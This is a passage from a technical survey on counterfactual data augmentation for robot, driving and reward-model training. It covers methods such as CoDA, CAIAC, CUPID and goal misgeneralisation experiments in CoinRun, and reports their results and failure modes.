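In the first section, an inequality limited how much an instruction could help to predict the action if the image nearly determined the instruction. Glossop and colleagues derive a bound in the other direction. Let a be the action, l the instruction, o the image and k the short command that describes the action. Because k depends only on the action, it cannot carry more information about the instruction than the action does, so

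I(a; l | o) ≥ H(k | o) − H(k | l, o).

The left side is the information the instruction gives about the action once the policy has seen the image. The first term on the right grows with the variety of commands recorded or generated for that image. The second term is zero if each instruction always goes with the same command. With four equally common commands at a boundary, each with its own instructions, the instruction gives at least two bits of information about the action. If the image appears with only one command, the bound is zero.

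The bound does not depend on whether the labels are correct. A program that consistently paired "go to the door" with a turn away from the door would achieve the same two bits, and the policy would learn to base its actions on the instruction but choose the wrong ones.

Eleven people checked 440 of the labels. They accepted about 60% of the descriptions of recorded movements and 70% of the counterfactual labels. The language model usually identified objects correctly, but often misjudged how the movement related to them. Some generated endings would probably have caused a collision.

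A 30% error rate would have made training fail in Alavi's example where one spurious feature was left unedited. But the judges rejected a label if it had even one fault, so many of the rejected labels may still have taught the robot something useful, such as turning left when told to.

### Results on real robots

The navigation data contained 16,000 recordings, with 65,000 descriptions and 86,000 generated endings. Glossop and colleagues trained one policy on all of it and another on the recordings and descriptions only. They tested both on 27 instructions in office hallways, a kitchen and a park, with five trials each. Adding the generated endings raised the success rate by 27 percentage points, roughly doubling it. The policy trained without them navigated competently but largely ignored the instructions. It could still succeed at "move between the rows of chairs", because avoiding the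 chairs was enough.

The final policy also did much better than the components that had labelled its data. When a vision-language model chose commands during the trial and the small policy carried them out, the robot performed poorly on every type of task. The model has access to the whole recording during labelling, but during a trial it has to choose a command before the result is known.

In a separate test on six instructions, the success rate was 63% both in the morning and at night, but it fell to 37% and 43% when a person walked in front of the robot. The robot often avoided the person and then failed to resume its task. Glossop and colleagues suggest that the lack of new images or the policy's slow reactions could be responsible.

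They applied the same idea to a robot arm, using 60,000 recordings from Bridge, a dataset of household tasks. If the robot had put corn in a pot and there was also a plate on the table, the new instruction could be "put the corn on the plate". Existing models supplied the intermediate command and the movement. In 60 trials per policy with distracting objects on the table, training on the 500,000 generated examples doubled the success rate. Without distractors, the policies trained with and without these examples performed similarly, which suggests the gain came from better use of the instruction rather than better grasping.

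These trials break a correlation in the training data because the scene no longer reveals the task. They do not separate the effect of the new instructions from the effect of more training examples, because no policy was trained on an equal number of additional ordinary recordings.

### Guidance and a few more demonstrations

Fang and colleagues try to strengthen the instruction's influence without generating data. Their method, Counterfactual Action Guidance, compares the action the policy chooses with the instruction to the action it would choose from the image alone, and exaggerates the difference:

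guided action = image-only action + ω · (full action − image-only action).

Suppose the familiar object is on the right and the requested one is on the left. Given only the image, the policy would move the gripper 10 cm to the right. Given the instruction as well, it would move the gripper 2 cm to the right. With ω = 1.5, the guided action is 10 + 1.5 × (2 − 10) = −2, or 2 cm to the left. With ω = 3, it is 14 cm to the left, which may be too far. In the experiments, large values of ω made the movements less accurate.

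The image-only action can come from the same policy with its instruction left blank, or from a separate network trained without instructions. The separate network worked better. On LIBERO-CF, it raised π0.5's success rate from 13.2% to 21.7% and lowered the rate at which the robot completed the practised task instead of the instructed one from 60.9% to 36.2%. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate rose only from 0.4% to 2.1%. Guidance can only redirect a policy toward skills it already has.

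Human demonstrations can supply the correct actions. On a real arm, Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 with 20 demonstrations of each favoured task and up to two of each neglected task. The table gives the combined results for four neglected tasks, with ten trials each.

| Demonstrations per neglected task | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| 1 | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
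| 2 | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

Two human demonstrations per task helped more than guidance alone, and combining the two worked best. The numbers are small and uneven across tasks. With guidance alone, all five extra successes came from the task of placing a cup on a plate.

### Driving away from the recorded path

A careful driver rarely drifts toward the kerb, so recordings of careful driving contain few examples of steering back. ChauffeurNet, a driving network that Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale presented in 2018, was an early attempt to supply them. A program displaced the car from its recorded path and fitted a smooth curve back to it, which provided the new action. Some of these altered paths ran into other cars or off the road, so training did not copy every path and also penalised such events. ChauffeurNet's input was a drawing of the scene from above, in which moving the car is easy.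 A policy that uses camera images also needs pictures from the new position.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, obtain such pictures by reconstructing each recorded street in three dimensions as a cloud of small coloured blobs, a technique called 3D Gaussian splatting. The program can then render the street from any nearby position. It generates data in four steps:

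1. Start from a recorded moment and ask an existing driving network for its plan.
2. Alter the plan by rotating it up to 10 degrees, warping it and adding noise.
3. Drive the altered plan in the simulator, render the new camera images, and score the result with rules about collisions, speed, distance from the lane and progress along the route.
4. Continue only from the highest-scoring versions, and stop any that score too low or stray too far from the recorded path.

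The distance is limited because rendered images deteriorate far from the original camera positions. As a result, the data cannot show a long detour. Within the limit, the images seem accurate enough for driving networks, since three such networks predicted the recorded path about equally well from real and rendered images.

Lin and colleagues use the data to train two additional networks and leave the original one unchanged. An adapter learns the correction that turns the original plan into the best-scoring alternative. A value model learns to predict a plan's future scores. On the road, the adapter proposes 20 plans and the car follows the one the value model rates highest.

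They tested this on nuScenes, a set of driving recordings from Singapore and Boston. The generated data came from Singapore scenes. The tests covered 70 of those scenes, 70 unseen scenes in Boston, and ten dangerous scenes with aggressive road users, such as a car cutting in. The score runs from 0 to 100 and multiplies the share of the route completed by a measure of safety and comfort.

| Original network | Singapore, before → after | Boston, before → after | Dangerous scenes, before → after |
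|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 19.4 → 66.4 | 22.2 → 60.9 | 4.5 → 70.4 |
| VAD | 31.9 → 67.0 | 29.3 → 61.2 | 16.0 → 74.7 |
| LTF | 46.7 → 60.0 | 41.9 → 57.0 | 24.2 → 56.3 |

Most of the improvement comes from cars getting further along their routes. In the dangerous scenes, LTF's route completion rose from 35.1% to 87.3%, while its collision-avoidance score fell from 80.9 to 72.0. A car that drives further has more chances to hit something, so the lower score does not necessarily mean that it drove more carelessly.

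Choosing among plans seems to matter more than copying the generated driving. A separate network that imitated the safe parts of the data scored 34.6 in Boston and 13.5 in the dangerous scenes. UniAD with the value model scored 60.9 in Boston, with or without the adapter. But in the dangerous scenes, the adapter increased route completion by about 20%.

In one ablation, Lin and colleagues made the reward incomplete by removing the value model's term for following the route. UniAD then completed only 6.9% of its route in Boston, compared with 91.1% with the full value model and no adapter. Its collision-avoidance score rose from 71.5 to 81.2, presumably because the vehicle hardly moved.

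The same simulator generated the training data and ran the tests, so a policy could have benefited from simulation quirks that don't exist on real roads. The Boston and dangerous scenes were new, but Lin and colleagues did not correlate a specific misleading feature with an action and then break that correlation. The gains therefore show better recovery and planning under changed conditions, but not whether the policy relied less on spurious features.

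### Removing a pedestrian from the picture

Testing whether a policy responds to a cause takes less information than training it to respond. A tester only needs to know that a plan should leave more room when a pedestrian is visible than when one isn't, not the exact braking distance. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) test six published driving policies this way in *Beyond the Leaderboard*. They erase a pedestrian from a real frame, fill in the background, and compare the policy's plans for the next 2.5 seconds for the two frames. They also darken and tint the original frame to resemble night. A separate object detector found the pedestrian in all of the original images, 90% of the darkened ones and 8.5% of those with the pedestrian erased.

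The main test used 246 scenes from Singapore. In most of them the car had been standing still, so a plan that doesn't change is often correct. Yang and colleagues therefore also ran the policies with the car's speed given as 4 or 8 metres per second, and selected the 787 cases in which the plan made without the pedestrian came within a metre of where the pedestrian would be. When the pedestrian was shown, the plan moved by at least half a metre and the clearance increased by at least half a metre in only 15 of these cases (1.9%).

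A policy can have a low collision rate without responding much to the pedestrian. On another set of frames at 8 metres per second, DiffusionDrive's plans hit the pedestrian in 7.6% of cases when the pedestrian was visible to the policy and 9.2% when not. AutoVLA's rates were 32.1% and 29.8%. The difference was at most 3.9 percentage points for all six policies. DiffusionDrive collided less often mainly because it planned to travel about half as far as the human driver.

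Removing the pedestrian changed every policy's plan less than darkening the image did, by a factor of 0.23 to 0.47. Part of this gap may reflect the size of the edits, since darkening alters the whole image and the pedestrian fills only a small part of it. More worryingly, three policies planned to go faster in the dark, DiffusionDrive by 37%, and passed closer to the pedestrian, whereas a cautious driver might slow down.

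These are single plans, and a car that replans several times a second might still brake later. The edited speeds can also conflict with the images, and a policy that sees several past frames may be able to tell that the car was stationary. Yang and colleagues diagnosed the fault but did not retrain any of the policies, so they did not test a remedy.

### Driving as if the road were empty

*CausalDrive* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also estimates what a car would do without other road users, but uses a planner. The planner takes the navigation command, the map and the car's current position and speed. It selects a suitable lane, follows the lanes that continue the route, plots a smooth curve from the car to the centre line, and sets a speed that suits the bends and stays within the speed limits. It outputs a nominal trajectory for the next four seconds.

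This trajectory would be a dangerous label for the finished policy, because the camera images still contain the other cars. Wei and colleagues use it only as an intermediate target. One network learns to predict the nominal trajectory, and another learns the difference between it and what the human driver did. If the nominal trajectory continues for 40 metres and the human stopped after 15 behind a queue, the second network must learn a correction of −25 metres. This second network generates several possible corrections, and a ranking network selects one of the resulting plans.

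The ablation confirms this danger on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from real driving recordings. The baseline policy scored 88.1 out of 100, while a version trained only on nominal trajectories scored 78.7. That version stayed on the drivable area slightly more often, but its score for keeping a safe time to collision fell from 94.7 to 70.7. Adding the corrections raised the overall score to 89.9, and adding the ranking network raised it further to 91.2, matching the best competing method, DiffusionDriveV2.

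CausalDrive's advantage was larger in scenes where the human departed substantially from the nominal trajectory, as in dense traffic. On those scenes in a newer version of the benchmark, it scored 82.3 and DiffusionDriveV2 scored 72.4. The gap over all scenes was only two points.

Wei and colleagues attribute the difference between the nominal and human trajectories to the driver's response to other road users. This assumes that the planner accounts for everything else that affects the driver's trajectory. But the driver may have slowed for a pothole that isn't on the map, or the planner may have chosen an unrealistic speed for a bend. The second network would then learn to associate the planner's error with whichever cars were nearby. NAVSIM's standard test doesn't show whether this happened, because it has the same correlations as the training data.

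### Better and worse answers from a language model

Labels for changed causes can also help train reward models, which score a language model's answers and can guide its training. A reward model may learn to favour long answers if people happened to prefer them in the training data. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) have a language model name the attributes that should determine quality, such as factual accuracy, and rewrite answers to be better or worse in one of them. The version that is better in that attribute is labelled as the better answer. To discourage reliance on other attributes, such as length, they also place pairs of answers under an unrelated question and label them as tied, since neither answers it. Training then penalises the reward model if it still scores the longer one higher. On RewardBench, which tests whether reward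 models recognise the better answer, this raised a nine-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 81.2% to 87.8%, compared with 82.5% for an earlier augmentation method. When each reward model picked the best of 32 answers, GPT-4 preferred the new model's choice in 44.8% of cases and the ordinary model's in 21.9%, and judged the rest as ties. The main experiments use the rewards to choose among a fixed language model's answers, not to train a language model. The labels also depend on the rewriting model's judgement, although the method still outperformed the earlier one when a smaller open model did the rewriting.

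## When does counterfactual data make a policy worse?

CoDA, MoCoDA and RSC-SAC each outperformed ordinary training in the papers that introduced them, but all three did much worse when other researchers ran them. Impossible transitions, too much synthetic data, and poor reimplementation of a competing method can each cause this.

### Results in other researchers' tests

In their kitchen tests of CAIAC, Armengol Urpí and colleagues also ran CoDA, which swaps parts of recordings that do not influence each other. They built a variant, CoDA-action, that keeps CoDA's network but, like CAIAC, considers only what the action influences. The table gives success rates in kitchens with combinations of object states that did not appear in the demonstrations.

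| Task | CAIAC | CoDA | CoDA-action | No augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Microwave | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Bottom burner | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Slide cabinet | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

CoDA did far worse than CAIAC here, but no worse than training without augmentation. In the smaller kitchen test, where only the cabinet's state differed from the demonstrations, the policy trained with CoDA opened the microwave in about 20% of attempts, while the policy trained without augmentation failed.

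The clearest harm came in the cube-pushing test, which had no misleading correlation. CoDA, CoDA-action and a version of RSC-SAC's augmentation all lowered the success rate, both with all the recordings and with a fifth of them. All three also did poorly at lifting one of four cubes once the cubes no longer lay in a line. In Ameperosa and colleagues' grocery-sorting test, CoDA also lowered success with new textures from 64.0% to 6.3%.

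MoCoDA, which draws new combinations and predicts their outcomes with a learned model, had similar trouble in the driving and robot-arm tasks of Ding and colleagues. Once the training correlation no longer held, it scored lower than plain SAC in five of the eight tasks. The gaps were widest in Crossing (0.22 against 0.81) and CarType (0.23 against 0.63). In the other three tasks it scored higher by at most 0.03, well within the spread between runs.

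MoCoDA also did badly in unchanged conditions, where its rewards ranged from 0.41 for opening a door to 0.79 for lifting a cube, on a scale where SAC earns 1 in the same conditions. Failing to break a correlation would not lower the reward while that correlation still held, so the generated data, or the way the policy learned from them, must have interfered with ordinary learning.

### Masks that miss real influences

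CoDA uses a network's attention weights to determine what to swap, but these weights do not measure causal influence. If two objects always move together in the recordings, the network can predict one from the other. If a demonstrator always does the same thing in a given position, the network can predict the arm's movement without using the action. CoDA may therefore base its swaps on the same spurious correlations it is meant to remove.

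This appears to have happened in the kitchen environment. According to Armengol Urpí and colleagues, the attention weights showed little influence of the action on anything, including the robot itself. CoDA-action could therefore treat nearly everything as safe to swap. They suggest that CoDA did somewhat less badly because its mask contains at least as many influences as CoDA-action's and so permits fewer swaps. In the pushing task, the weights did not even show that a cube's present position affects its next one.

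They also measured how well each method's scores distinguish cases with influence from cases without it in the pushing task. For reference labels, they assumed that the gripper could affect a cube only within 7 cm. They calculated the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a randomly chosen case with influence scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing gives 0.5. CAIAC reached about 0.9 and varied little across ten trained networks. The attention weights were inaccurate and varied so much between networks that no single threshold suited them all. Chuck and colleagues also found attention weights unreliable on different tasks.

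Pitis and colleagues had reason to trust the attention weights, because the same kind of network identified influences almost perfectly in their world of bouncing shapes. Even there, policies did better with the true mask than with the learned one. The researchers also warned that a mask that fits poorly or does not carry over to the swapped states could create causally invalid data and hurt performance.

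CoDA worked well in its original paper's pushing task, which used the same simulated robot but the 10 cm rule instead of a learned mask. The poor result in CAIAC's pushing test is therefore evidence against the learned mask more than against swapping itself. The experiments also differed in other ways, since CoDA's policy learned by trial and error and CAIAC's learned from fixed recordings. Running CoDA with the 10 cm rule on CAIAC's recordings would have shown whether the learned mask was responsible, but Armengol Urpí and colleagues did not include that comparison.

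MoCoDA also needs a mask. Pitis and colleagues treat CoDA as a special case of MoCoDA that uses fragments of recordings instead of the model's predictions. They wrote the mask by hand for their test with two boxes, whereas Ding and colleagues gave MoCoDA an approximate causal graph. If that graph lacked a real influence, MoCoDA would draw related variables independently, produce impossible states, and predict their outcomes without a necessary input. An unnecessary influence would do less damage because it would only preserve some of the old correlation. Missing influences could explain the low rewards in unchanged conditions, but nobody checked this by running MoCoDA with the true graph on these tasks.

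### Comparisons by the authors of a rival method

Researchers usually know their own method best and choose tasks that suit it. The kitchen environment suits CAIAC, which doesn't account for influences between objects, and RSC-SAC's developers designed the eight tasks on which it performed best.

To make the comparison fairer, Armengol Urpí and colleagues tuned the influence threshold the same way for every method that needed one, and gave CoDA's network the same extra recordings of random movements as CAIAC's. But they wrote their own version of CoDA's network, and had to rebuild RSC from its description because its code was not public.

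Their version of RSC altered whole objects instead of single numbers, which should have made its samples more plausible. It also used a transformer like CoDA's in place of the original dynamics model, whose training penalises unnecessary inputs. This may have mattered, since in Ding and colleagues' own ablation, removing the learned mask halved RSC-SAC's reward on the Behavior task. The setting was also harder, because the policy learned from fixed recordings. RSC-SAC was designed for an agent that keeps collecting new experience, which can correct some of the damage from a bad prediction.

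In the pushing test with few recordings, CAIAC, the authors' own method, did worse than a version of MBPO, which trains a dynamics model on the recordings and uses it to predict several steps ahead. But MBPO did poorly in the four-cube test, where the correlation in the training data no longer held.

### What a policy learns from an impossible transition

Suppose a mask misses that a robot arm is pulling a cabinet open. The program may then copy the opening cabinet into another recording where the arm is idle nearby, creating a transition in which the cabinet opens by itself.

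Offline reinforcement learning can turn a few such examples into a large mistake. Say that opening the cabinet earns a reward of 1 and ends the task, and that each step of delay reduces the reward's value by 5%. If it takes the arm 20 steps to open the cabinet, starting now is worth 0.95¹⁹, or about 0.38. Waiting never opens it. But if the cabinet opens by itself in 5% of the examples of waiting, the estimated value Q of waiting indefinitely satisfies

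Q = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 × Q,

which gives 0.51. The policy learns to stand still. Each estimate includes the value of the next wait, so the small chance of a free reward adds up over time. In this example, waiting looks better than acting as soon as impossible openings exceed about 3% of the examples.

The opposite error, making an action look worse than it is, does less harm here. If the program replaces the cabinet in the gripper with one that stays shut, pulling seems to fail. If this affects 5% of the final pulls and the arm can pull again, the estimated value of opening the cabinet falls by only about 0.3%. Reinforcement learning favors the action with the highest estimated value, so it tends to exploit errors that make an action look too good.

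Behaviour cloning does not use the next state in a single transition, so an impossible outcome does not affect it directly. It can affect the policy when a program labels recordings with goals taken from later states, as in CAIAC's kitchen tests. If augmentation adds an opening cabinet to a recording of the arm moving the kettle, the program may label that recording with the goal "cabinet open". The policy then learns to reach for the kettle when the goal is to open the cabinet.

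A dynamics model can spread the error further. Armengol Urpí and colleagues combined CAIAC with MBPO, training the model on both recorded and swapped transitions. The combination ranked between CAIAC alone and MBPO alone in two tests. MBPO did best of the three in the pushing test with few recordings, and CAIAC did best in the four-cube test. They suspect that the small share of impossible swaps made the model less accurate, and that its errors accumulated over several predicted steps. If each step had a 5% chance of going wrong, 23% of five-step predictions would contain an error.

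Invalid data are not always harmful. Pitis and colleagues trained a dynamics model on only 2,000 transitions of the bouncing shapes and tried swapping shapes regardless of collisions. The model predicted new transitions slightly better than one trained without swaps, which they attributed to the random swaps making the small dataset harder to memorise. The improvement was much larger when the swaps took collisions into account. In MoCoDA's test with a point moving around a square, randomly drawn actions also improved the policy's route. *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023), a thesis that covers the experiment, reports that none of the dynamics models predicted well for those actions. The policy may have benefited from data about the missing diagonal route even though the data were inaccurate.

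### Checking whether the samples are possible

A designer with a simulator can test swapped transitions before training on them, as Armengol Urpí and colleagues did with their kitchen replays. They replayed each sample 50 times, fitted a normal distribution to the resulting end states, and calculated the likelihood of the synthetic end state under that distribution. Most of CAIAC's samples had a high likelihood. CoDA and CoDA-action produced some plausible samples, but most had a low likelihood.

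They also compared how many combinations of object states each method covered.

| Data | Share of possible combinations covered |
|---|---|
| Recordings only | 30% |
| With CoDA-action | 42% |
| With CoDA | 48% |
| With CAIAC | 52% |

CoDA's coverage is nearly as good as CAIAC's, but CAIAC's policy succeeded more than four times as often with the kettle. A program that ignores physics can easily produce new combinations, so coverage is of little use unless the designer also checks that the transitions are possible.

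The likelihood check does not give the percentage of impossible samples, and it can assign a very low likelihood to a harmless discrepancy of a few millimetres if all 50 replays end in almost the same place. It also tests only the physics, so a sample in which the arm reaches for a kettle that is no longer there would pass.

Ding and colleagues checked their samples by plotting them. In the Lift task, green cubes appeared on the left of the table and red ones on the right. When they altered the states and predicted the outcomes without the learned mask, the new trajectories mixed the colours but lost the spatial pattern of the recorded ones. With the mask, the trajectories mixed the colours and kept that pattern. Plots like this can reveal obvious faults but may miss subtler ones.

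### How much synthetic data to use

Even valid samples can make a policy worse if there are too many of them, because they change how often each situation appears in the training data. If 20% of the recorded transitions involve contact between the parts that CoDA swaps, adding one contact-free copy per recording lowers the share to 10%, and adding five lowers it to about 3%. A policy that has to hit a ball or push a block may then have too few examples of contact to learn from.

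Pitis and colleagues varied the amount of swapped data in Pong. The table gives the average success rate (%) over ten training runs for different ratios of synthetic to real transitions.

| Real transitions | None | One | Two | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 13.2 | 43.8 | 41.6 | 40.9 | 38.4 |
| 50,000 | 22.8 | 66.6 | 58.4 | 64.4 | 62.5 |
| 75,000 | 43.2 | 73.4 | 71.6 | 76.7 | 75.0 |
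| 100,000 | 63.0 | 77.8 | 77.4 | 82.7 | 76.6 |
| 150,000 | 77.4 | 82.2 | 84.0 | 85.8 | 84.2 |
| 250,000 | 78.2 | 85.0 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 87.0 |

One synthetic transition per real one worked best with the two smallest datasets. Three worked best with most of the larger ones, though two was slightly better at 250,000. This may be because the mask also learned from the real transitions, so a larger dataset may have led to fewer invalid swaps. But most of the differences between ratios are small compared with their standard errors, which range from about one to five percentage points. Every ratio beat training without swaps, so in Pong the ratio mattered less than whether to swap at all.

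Less accurate data helped only when real data were scarce. Pitis and colleagues also expanded the recordings with MBPO's predictions before making three swaps per real transition. This raised the success rate from 64.4% to 70.4% with 50,000 real transitions, but lowered it from 87.8% to 78.3% with 250,000. Using the 250,000 recorded transitions alone gave about the same success rate as the 78.3% result.

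When Ding and colleagues had RSC-SAC alter only 1% of each training batch, the policy behaved almost exactly like one trained with plain SAC and gained no robustness. Higher shares gradually reduced its reward in unchanged conditions and raised it when the correlation ended. The policy did well in both cases between 20% and 70%, but its performance fell sharply in both above 80%. Ding and colleagues say the policy became too conservative. The altered transitions also contain the model's prediction errors, which would matter more at such high shares, but the experiment does not distinguish between these causes.

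CAIAC tolerated a larger share of swapped data. Armengol Urpí and colleagues varied this share in the test where the microwave had always appeared beside an open cabinet. Success at opening the microwave beside a closed cabinet rose as the share increased to 90%, but with only swapped data it fell and varied widely between training runs. Success with the kettle, whose surroundings had not changed, hardly depended on the share, so testing only the kettle would not have shown a designer which share to use.

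In the linear steering example, the misleading feature lost all its influence only when it was redrawn in every case. That calculation assumed that every redrawn example was valid and that redrawing changed nothing else. CAIAC's swaps meet neither condition perfectly, and Armengol Urpí and colleagues conclude that limiting selection bias requires some real data.

The results also do not support a common upper limit on the share of synthetic data. At five synthetic transitions per real one, or 83% of the data, CoDA still helped in Pong, but RSC-SAC's policies failed. CoDA also improved learning in the bouncing-shapes environment when about seven in eight training examples were synthetic. For the four-cube test, Armengol Urpí and colleagues set the default share at 90% for every method, which suits CAIAC but gives a method with many invalid samples little chance of success.

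### A few levels with a moved coin

Earlier experiments with video games show how much varied training data can help when the altered examples are certain to be valid. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studied CoinRun, a game in which the player runs past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still ran competently to the end and often missed the coin. They called this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

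They then trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. The more often they moved it, the less often the agent ran to the end without the coin. The agent learned by playing these levels, so the game produced the correct consequences of each action and nobody had to edit a recording. The coin was also visible, so an agent that went to it could succeed in every level, while one that ran to the end failed in some. In the steering example, by contrast, the true cause was noisy, so the misleading feature remained useful in the unaltered cases.

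A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) varied the range of coin positions instead. Spreading coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level during training was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere in later tests. The training positions only had to vary enough to separate the coin from the end of the level.

The share of coins an agent collects can overstate how well it has learned to seek them. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin always at the right collected it in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline that chose at random between running and jumping to the right did only 3.63 percentage points worse. Many of the coins were in the agents' path, and the trained agent may have gained its small lead by avoiding monsters and lava.

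*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) repeated this kind of test with other simulated tasks, varying the share of training levels in which the intended goal and a misleading substitute call for different behaviour. Agents that did badly at the intended goal were still good at reaching the substitute, which suggests that they had learned the wrong goal and not merely lost their skills. In a task with keys and chests, agents trained only on levels that separated the two goals never saw levels with few keys and many chests, and they did worse on those levels than agents trained on a mixture.

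## How does augmentation compare with other remedies?

Designers can also deal with a misleading feature by choosing among the existing demonstrations, testing what the policy depends on, or guiding what it focuses on. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that shows how these remedies differ from augmentation. A person teaches a robot arm to pick up a coffee cup, and a bowl is next to the cup in every demonstration.

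Suppose the bowl is always exactly 10 cm to the left of the cup. Let c be the cup's position and b the bowl's, in centimetres from the left end of the counter. The gripper should go to c, but because b = c − 10, the rule

target = w·c + (1 − w)·(b + 10)

fits every demonstration for any value of w. If someone moves the bowl another 6 cm to the left, a policy with w = 0.5 misses the cup by 3 cm. More demonstrations with the same arrangement would not help, since they fit every value of w too. Each remedy favours w = 1 in a different way.

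| Remedy | How it deals with the bowl | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | Adds copies with the bowl elsewhere | Knowledge that the bowl is irrelevant, and realistic edits |
| Selection | Gives more weight to recordings with the bowl elsewhere | Some such recordings, and a way to find them |
| Intervention | Tries out policies that use different features | Trials with a score, an expert to question, or control over the starting state |
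| Human guidance | Directs the policy's attention to the cup | Gaze recordings, markers or descriptions |

### Choosing among the demonstrations

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, select demonstrations by their estimated effect on the robot's success. The method has four steps:

1. Train a policy on the demonstrations, run it (25 times in the real-robot tests), and score each run 1 for success and −1 for failure.
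2. For every action in these runs, estimate how giving a particular demonstration slightly more weight in training would change the action's log-probability.
3. Add up these changes within each run, multiply the sum by the run's score, and average over the runs.
4. Remove the demonstrations with the lowest averages and train a new policy.

Suppose a demonstration raises the summed log-probability of the actions by 0.2 in a failed run and by 0.05 in a successful one. With the failed run counted as negative, its average is (−0.2 + 0.05)/2 = −0.075, so it probably does more harm than good. The second step uses influence functions, which estimate the change from the gradients and curvature of the training loss, so the program does not have to retrain the policy once for every demonstration.

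In one test, a robot arm had to take a book from a shelf. It could pull the book out horizontally if nothing lay on top, but otherwise had to pull it vertically so that the upper book would not fall. The 120 demonstrations linked the background to the movement:

| Situation | White background | Dark background |
|---|---|---|
| Book alone, horizontal pull | 60 | 0 |
| Another book on top, vertical pull | 20 | 40 |

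The tests always used the white background. The original policy often pulled horizontally despite a book on top, and succeeded in 44% of trials. CUPID then removed half the training demonstrations, many of them horizontal pulls in front of the white background, and a new policy trained on the rest succeeded in 84%. With 25 trials per policy, the 95% intervals are roughly 27–63% and 65–94%, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain.

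Two other selection methods did not solve the problem. One trained a classifier to tell successful runs from failed ones, but it appears to have associated failure with the stacked book instead of the background. The other favoured demonstrations with predictable movements and therefore kept too many horizontal pulls.

CUPID depended on the 20 demonstrations of a stacked book in front of the white background. Without them, the single book would always have appeared in front of white and the stacked book in front of dark, so no selection could have broken the correlation. Removing 40 of the single-book demonstrations would leave 20 of each kind in front of white. But selection cannot add demonstrations of a single book in front of a dark background. A policy trained on the balanced set might still treat a dark background as a signal to pull vertically, and the tests could not reveal whether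 it did.

Augmentation could supply the missing combination. Repainting the 40 dark backgrounds white would give 60 demonstrations of each movement against a white background, and repainting the white ones dark would do the same for dark backgrounds. The recorded movements would remain correct, and the designer would not have to discard any demonstrations. This would work even without the 20 counterexamples, provided the edits looked real. But the designer would have to know that the background was the problem, which CUPID does not require. Agia and colleagues did not test this alternative.

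CUPID needs to observe the policy in the conditions that make it fail. In another test, the robot could put a bin under a shelf by sliding it or by lifting it into position first. The training data had 80 demonstrations of sliding and 40 of lifting, and the policy always slid the bin. When the researchers changed how the bin's weight was distributed, every attempt failed. Recordings of the original bin could not have shown which strategy would fail. CUPID traced the failures to the sliding demonstrations, and policies trained on its selections succeeded in 84–88% of trials.

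Discarding demonstrations can also do harm. In a simulated assembly task, removing almost any of them lowered the success rate. The designer also has to decide how many to remove, and estimating the demonstrations' influence takes about as much computation as training the policy. Selections made for a small policy improved the large pretrained policy π0 in two real tasks, neither of which was the bookshelf task.

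### Testing what the policy depends on

To find the features that caused the expert's actions, de Haan and colleagues compared policies that used different inputs. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ possible subsets, or more than a billion for 30 inputs. They trained a single network rather than a separate policy for each subset. For every training example, they hid a random subset of the inputs and gave the network a list of which ones were hidden. The trained network could act as the policy for any subset.

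The program tries different subsets of the inputs in the environment and records each attempt's total reward. It fits a linear model that gives every input a weight, then more often chooses subsets whose inputs have high weights. In the driving example from the first section, attempts that used the brake light would tend to earn low rewards, so the brake light's weight would fall. Alternatively, the program can find states in which the subsets lead to different actions and request the expert's action for those states.

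In MountainCar and Hopper, the search identified the true causes and left out the planted previous action. It needed tens of attempts, while GAIL, an imitation method that also learns by acting, needed about 1,500 on Hopper. In the Atari games, another network first compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers. In Pong and UpNDown, the search performed as well as policies trained on compressed images without the misleading symbol, and it improved the reward in Enduro. Asking the expert did not work in these games, perhaps because agreement with the expert is an imperfect measure of reward.

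The search works best if each input describes a separate feature. When de Haan and colleagues mixed MountainCar's inputs mathematically, the reward after the search fell from −137 to −145 when the search used trials, and from −140 to −165 when it used questions to an expert. Hiding inputs cannot help when both correlated features matter, as with the colour and location of the kettles.

Trials can be dangerous for a real car, and an expert may not be available. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) avoids both problems by varying the starting state of the demonstrations. In one task, the policy must balance a pole on a moving cart, and the colour of a square in the corner of the image shows the previous action. If the experimenter chooses the starting positions of the cart and pole at random, they are unrelated to the square's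 colour at that moment.

For each feature of the first image, the program looks for a state variable that is statistically related both to the feature and to the expert's next few actions. The cart's position is related to how the cart looks and to how the expert moves it, so the program keeps that part of the image. It finds no such variable for the coloured square, so it hides the square. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions and with unlimited demonstrations, the program never hides a feature that influences the expert, though it may keep some that don't.

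This can fail in the kitchen from the first section. The demonstrator always opens the cabinet before the microwave, so their movements depend on whether the cabinet starts open, and the program would probably keep the cabinet's starting position. Varying that position would not break the correlation either, because the cabinet would still be open before every reach for the microwave.

On the pole-balancing task, the resulting policy performed nearly as well as one trained with the square covered by hand. A gap remained on a task with a two-jointed arm, probably because the program could not fully separate the features in the image. Both tasks were simple simulations with a deliberately added irrelevant feature, and the method needs a record of the true state variables.

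### Guiding the policy's attention

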